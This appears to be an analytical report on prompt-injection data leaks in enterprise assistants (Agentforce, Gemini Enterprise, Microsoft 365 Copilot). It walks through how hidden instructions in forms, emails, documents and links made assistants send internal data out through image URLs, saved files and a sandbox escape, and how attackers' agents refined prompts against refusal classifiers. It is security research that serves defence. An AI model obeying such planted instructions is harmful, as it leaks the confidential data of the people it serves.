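The permission check at retrieval has a similar weakness, because it depends on how well the company maintains its access settings. Bertram describes an analyst who can read a library of board papers because somebody added a project group to it three years ago. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, Copilot summarises the papers. The check works correctly, since the analyst has permission to open the file, but nobody checks whether the group still needs access.

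A DLP rule for the papers' label would keep Copilot from summarising them, but the analyst could still open them directly. To solve the underlying problem, the company has to withdraw access that nobody needs any more.

John reports that Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Typical causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems were built for people, who give up after enough fruitless searching, whereas agents don't get tired. He also said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. Zenity sells products for monitoring agents, and John's article gives no figures for these cases. Still, a badly shared file does seem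 much easier to find once an assistant searches for it.

Oversharing also gives an outsider more chances to reach a file, because the assistant of anyone who can open it becomes a possible target. Suppose an attack on any one employee's assistant has a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing the budget file. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.5 per cent when five employees can open the file and 86 per cent when 2,000 can. The real increase would be smaller, since one repair or filter can stop every attempt.

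Microsoft provides tools for finding links that make files too widely available and has added a way to disable many of them at once. Deciding which links people still need is harder, because the person who shared a file may have left the company.

Concern about this work seems to have slowed Copilot's adoption. In a survey published on 21 July 2026 by CoreView, a company that sells software for managing and securing Microsoft 365, two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, attributes this to fear of exposing confidential data. But only 73 per cent of those organisations gave as their reason that AI might surface confidential information from inside the company. That is about half of all the organisations surveyed:

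0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49.

Palmer describes the respondents as security leaders but does not say how many there were or how CoreView chose them. The survey also combines delays with cancellations, so a company that waited a month to review its sharing links counts the same as one that gave up on Copilot. CoreView benefits if companies see Microsoft 365 as hard to secure, and its chief executive blamed the delays on "a decade of sharing links and permissions nobody cleaned up". That explanation fits Microsoft's warning about oversharing, but the two-thirds figure needs a second source.

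## September 2025 to December 2026: new leaks in other assistants and in Copilot

Careful permissions and labels limit how much data an outsider can take through an assistant, but they don't stop the outsider's text from reaching it. In four leaks published between September 2025 and December 2026, that text arrived in several ways. It came from a form on a company's website in ForcedLeak, from a shared document, an invitation or an email in GeminiJack, and from a link in SearchLeak. ReLeak used an email, as EchoLeak had. Security companies found all four leaks, and the makers of the assistants fixed them before the details became public.

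### ForcedLeak: a web form and an expired address

Companies use Salesforce to keep records of their customers and sales. Its Agentforce platform adds AI agents that employees can question about those records. Many companies also have a Web-to-Lead form for potential buyers on their public website. Salesforce stores each entry as a new record, so anyone can write text into the company's database.

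Researchers at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, put hidden instructions in the form's description field. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that Agentforce carried them out later, when an employee used it for normal work. The agent gathered customer data and put it into a request for an image. SC Media lists email addresses, details of possible sales and historical records among the data an attacker could reach.

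Agentforce could load content only from a list of allowed sites, which should have blocked the request. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma registered it for about $5, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*. The list identified the domain only by name, so Agentforce could still load content from it after the owner changed. EchoLeak had also bypassed a list of this kind, but it did so through a Teams service that Microsoft still owned and that forwarded the data.

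Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. By 8 September Salesforce was enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce, and it has also regained control of the expired domain. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce called the list a defence against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so it expected some injections to still succeed. Form entries can still reach the model together with customer records, and the list protects those records only while every address on it belongs to someone trustworthy.

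The Hacker News also repeats advice to search existing form entries for unusual instructions. This is sensible because a planted entry can sit in the database for months before an employee asks about it. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, points out that companies that had not turned on Web-to-Lead were not at risk. No real victims are known. In the demonstration, the data went to a monitoring server that Noma had set up, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

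### GeminiJack: two services that shared retrieval

The second leak Noma found was in Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant. An attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025) explains that when any employee later ran a standard search, the assistant retrieved the planted instructions and followed them with that employee's permissions. It could search the employee's Gmail, Docs and Calendar for sensitive terms and put what it found into the address of an external image.

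The employee only had to search as usual, so this was a zero-click attack, and as in EchoLeak the permission check did not help.

Google confirmed Noma's report in August 2025. Besides closing the image route, it had separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search by December, according to Rankiteo's *Noma Security*, so that the two no longer shared retrieval or the processes that use the language model. Vertex AI Search, since renamed Agent Search, is a service for developers. Google Cloud's *Agent Search on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes it as a way to build search over a company's own websites and data, and as a component for other AI applications.

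This changed the architecture. When two products share a retrieval system, a weakness in how it handles planted text can affect both. With separate systems, Google could set stricter rules for an assistant that reads private mail without changing how developers search a public product catalogue.

But the repair separated two products, which is different from separating external content from internal data. An attacker's email is in the employee's mailbox, which Gemini Enterprise has to search to be useful. If Ana's company used it, her supplier's offer and her budget would presumably still enter the same context, and it is unclear how the separation alone would stop an instruction in the offer. Noma warned that similar flaws may persist as AI systems gain broader access to company data. As with ForcedLeak, no real victim is known.

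### SearchLeak: a question written by the attacker

Microsoft 365 Copilot has a page for searching a company's emails, meetings and files, and a link to this page can include the search text. Researchers at Varonis, a data security company, found that Copilot treated this text as instructions and carried them out as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link, and an employee only had to click it. Taler (2026) notes in *SearchLeak* that filters for fraudulent links did not block the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft site.

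Unlike in the other three cases, the instruction was not in anything Copilot retrieved. Every item it fetched could be internal, so neither source separation nor the DLP option that excludes external email would have prevented the leak. Research systems such as CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, so they would have trusted the attacker's text if the page had passed it to them as that request. Their policy checks might still have blocked the transfer, but only if those checks covered images in replies.

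SearchLeak was still a scope violation, because an outsider's text determined which internal data Copilot used and where that data went. The search page could have prevented it by showing the text and waiting for the employee to submit it, although some people would probably have submitted it without reading it.

Two other defences failed after Copilot had followed the instruction. Copilot was supposed to convert any image code in its answer to plain text, but it did this only after finishing the answer. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so the browser requested the image before the conversion. The list of permitted sites didn't block the request because the image address belonged to Bing. Bing has a feature that fetches a picture from any address it receives to analyse it, so Bing's servers passed the data on to the attacker.

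Aim had found the same weakness in Teams, another Microsoft service, a year earlier. Taler advises companies to treat every permitted site that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for data to leak, and to sanitize answers as the browser displays them.

The attack Taler describes step by step takes the title of one email, which may contain a security code. Taler also lists salary information, acquisition plans and meeting notes among the data at risk. That list is based on what Copilot can search for the user, and the published steps do not show an attacker taking each kind of data.

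Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published it on 15 June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes the attack as a research demonstration and says there were no reports of active exploitation.

### Two scores for one flaw

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports. The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, gave it 7.5. "Critical" is a category in Microsoft's rating system, separate from the numerical score.

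The difference probably comes from a single setting, which records whether the attack needs the victim to do something. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) says that Microsoft cited the required user interaction as a reason for its lower score. Consider an easy attack over the internet that needs no account, exposes confidential data and has no other effect. The standard formula is then

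score = 3.595 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × u,

where u is 0.62 if the victim must act and 0.85 otherwise. The results are about 6.43 and 7.48, and the standard rounds them up to 6.5 and 7.5.

Two other Copilot flaws had these settings. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) shows a score of 6.5 for a flaw that required user interaction, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-26164* shows 7.5 for one that did not. If the database applied the second flaw's settings to SearchLeak, it assumed the victim did not have to do anything. Microsoft's score seems more accurate here, since the employee had to click a link.

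### ReLeak: three new routes out of Copilot

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each began like EchoLeak, with hidden instructions in an email that Copilot fetched while answering an employee's ordinary question. The employee didn't have to open the email.

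Microsoft's XPIA classifiers did not stop any of the three attacks. Colantuoni (2026) explains in *ReLeak: furto di dati tramite Microsoft 365 Copilot* that Copilot did not carry out direct instructions but could be made to follow ones that looked like legitimate requests. Aim's first email had got past the classifiers in 2025 in much the same way, by appearing to address the employee.

This time Cato's researchers directed AI agents that generated tests, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts, according to Antipov (2026) in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*. Nasr and colleagues had defeated spotlighting and other published defences by similarly revising their attacks repeatedly.

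**Images.** In the first attack, Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image through Bing, which sent the data on to the attacker's server. Antipov notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed a click. Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak in early June, but Cato reported the new flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so data could still be leaked through Bing after the repair. It is not clear whether Cato used the same Bing feature as Varonis.

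The second attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The instructions made Copilot put confidential data in a link inside a file and save the file to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's background software later processed the file and followed the link, even if the employee never opened the file. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests, the requests reached the server between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended.

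The delay makes this attack harder to notice. If Copilot had saved such a file while answering Ana's question about the offer, she could have read a correct comparison and closed the chat before her price limit left the company. The request also came from Microsoft's servers, as ShadowLeak's had come from OpenAI's, so it would not have passed through her company's network.

Microsoft asks users to approve actions that could send content out, such as an email. Saving a file in the company's own storage does not look like such an action, and the victim in ReLeak did not have to approve anything. Having the new file inherit the source's confidential label would not necessarily have helped either, because a label alone does not stop a service that can read the file from following a link in it.

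**Code.** The third attack used the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run Python programs, for example to calculate an average from a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be isolated. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. Cato got around this restriction and had Copilot's code send confidential data directly to an outside server, without needing an image or a service to forward the request.

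In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, published on 6 August, Lahav (2026) described an escape from the same sandbox that began with a malicious document. Agents that companies build with two other Microsoft products, Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, can also use the code interpreter, but Antipov writes that nobody has confirmed that the flaws Cato reported affect these agents.

### Microsoft's repairs and response

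Microsoft fixed the most direct route first. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the saved files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The first fix came four to seven weeks after Cato sent its reports, and the other two came about 12 to 16 weeks after. All three were faster than the EchoLeak fix, which took five months, but employees' data could still have leaked through the Bing route until mid-November.

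Microsoft made the changes on its own servers and said in its advisory that customers did not need to do anything. Pixel Magazine wrote that the problem is solved for those who keep Microsoft 365 up to date, which is misleading because customers had no update to install.

Microsoft rated the code interpreter flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. Antipov reports that the original score was 7.4. Under the scoring formula, changing the user-interaction setting from "required" to "none" would produce exactly this increase for a flaw that exposed confidential data beyond the affected component. People might disagree about that setting because the victim never opens the attacker's email or clicks anything in it, but does have to ask Copilot a question. The records for the other two flaws were not yet public when Cato published its findings.

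Faisal writes in the introduction that, according to Microsoft, no customers were affected, but in the article itself, Cato says only that it knew of none. Cato's statement is weaker because Cato cannot see most of the requests that passed through Microsoft's services. Microsoft could look for unusual requests from Bing or from its file processing, as it was able to after EchoLeak.

The table compares the four disclosures. No real victim is publicly known for any of them.

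| Leak | Source of the outsider's text | Internal data within reach | Outgoing channel | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Form on the company's website | Customer and sales records | Image from an expired domain that was still trusted | Enforced list of trusted addresses, by 8 September 2025 |
| GeminiJack, Google Gemini Enterprise | Shared document, invitation or email | Gmail, Docs and Calendar | External image | Separated the assistant from Vertex AI Search, by December 2025 |
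| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link that the employee clicked | Emails, meetings and files | Image fetched through Bing | Change on Microsoft's servers, early June 2026 |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Unread email | Confidential data the employee could open | Image fetched through Bing; link in a saved file; code in the sandbox | Three changes on Microsoft's servers, 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

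### Why new abilities keep adding channels

Faisal observes that Copilot's abilities to display images, write files and run code each became a new way for data to leave. Each passes the model's output to another program that can, or might, contact the internet. An image makes the browser send a request, a saved file goes to Microsoft's background software, and Python code can try to open a connection itself. A plain text answer, by contrast, can leak data only if a person does something with it.

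Let E mean that external content can influence the model, and I that it can use internal data. Let C₁ to Cₙ be the possible outgoing channels. Then

a leak is possible = E and I and (C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₙ).

Closing the Bing route removes one C, but a new file generator may add another. The whole expression becomes false only if E, I, or every C is removed. Microsoft's repairs to Copilot closed particular channels but left E and I in place, because employees want the assistant to read their incoming mail along with their files.

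The three ReLeak routes required different repairs. Microsoft already had the right rule for the sandbox, since code that calculates an average doesn't need the internet, but its software failed to enforce it. The list of permitted image sites was enforced, but its exception for Bing was too broad. The saved-file route is difficult to fix because the link looked like part of an ordinary company document by the time the background software found it. To apply Denning's rule, that software would have needed information showing that the link contained data from a confidential email and that an outsider could read whatever reached the server.

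Lampson's rule lets a confined program call only other confined programs, with an exception for trusted ones. Microsoft had good reasons to trust Bing and its own file processing, which weren't hostile, but both would contact an address an attacker had chosen, and Lampson's exception doesn't protect against that. Anyone who adds a feature to Copilot therefore has to check every service that might later handle its output, including services other teams built long before Copilot existed.

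A company could also give up some abilities, several of which OpenAI's Lockdown Mode turns off. Microsoft's DLP option for external email removes E for most incoming messages. This option should have stopped all three ReLeak attacks if it was working correctly, because each depended on an external email.

Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That is fair about Copilot's default behaviour, since an outsider's email could still direct the assistant a year later. But Cato gives Microsoft too little credit for repairing each route faster than before and for the new email filter and DLP option, although both were still in preview when Cato reported the flaws.

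### How much the disclosures prove

Noma, Varonis and Cato all sell security products. Simonovich published ReLeak on a website whose menu lists AI security for employees, applications and agents. These companies benefit when customers worry about their assistants, and they choose which findings to publish and how alarming to make the names.

This is not a good reason to doubt that the leaks worked. Salesforce, Google and Microsoft all changed their products after receiving the reports, and Microsoft gave SearchLeak and the code interpreter flaw official severity ratings. The companies had good reason to dispute a false report. The details are harder to check because the researchers responsibly waited for the repairs before publishing, so nobody outside the companies can now repeat the attacks on the unrepaired products.

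The demonstrations also provide little evidence of how often an attack would succeed. One success is enough to show that a leak is possible, however many attempts came before it. Cato's agents learned from Copilot's refusals, so Copilot must have blocked some attempts. Without knowing how many, one can't tell whether an attacker with the same skills would need ten emails or ten thousand. An attacker would also need the employee to ask a question that brings up the email, which the researchers could arrange in their own tests.

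Severity scores don't fill this gap, because they describe how serious an attack could be if it happened. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Exploit Intel gives EPSS estimates of 0.06 and 0.10 per cent for the two similar Copilot flaws with severity scores of 6.5 and 7.5. These estimates are also of limited use, because Microsoft had already repaired the flaws on its own servers, which left attackers little to exploit.

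The four disclosures in 15 months also don't establish a trend, because they are only a selection. Microsoft disclosed three other critical flaws in its Copilot products on 7 May 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data*. In August, Varonis announced another leak, described in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The number of reports depends on how many researchers are looking and how good their tools are, and AI agents have made the search easier. A rise in reports could therefore mean that assistants are becoming less safe, or that researchers are finding old weaknesses sooner.

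The lack of known victims is also weak evidence. An employee who received a normal answer would have no reason to report anything, and a company could not see a request that travelled from Bing to an attacker's server. But criminals who can get passwords with an ordinary fraudulent email may not need anything as elaborate as ReLeak. Vendors could reduce the uncertainty by searching their logs for the requests that each repaired flaw would have produced and publishing the results, including how far back the logs go. Microsoft's public advisories for these flaws are much briefer than that. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which covers the leak that Varonis announced in August, says that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve".
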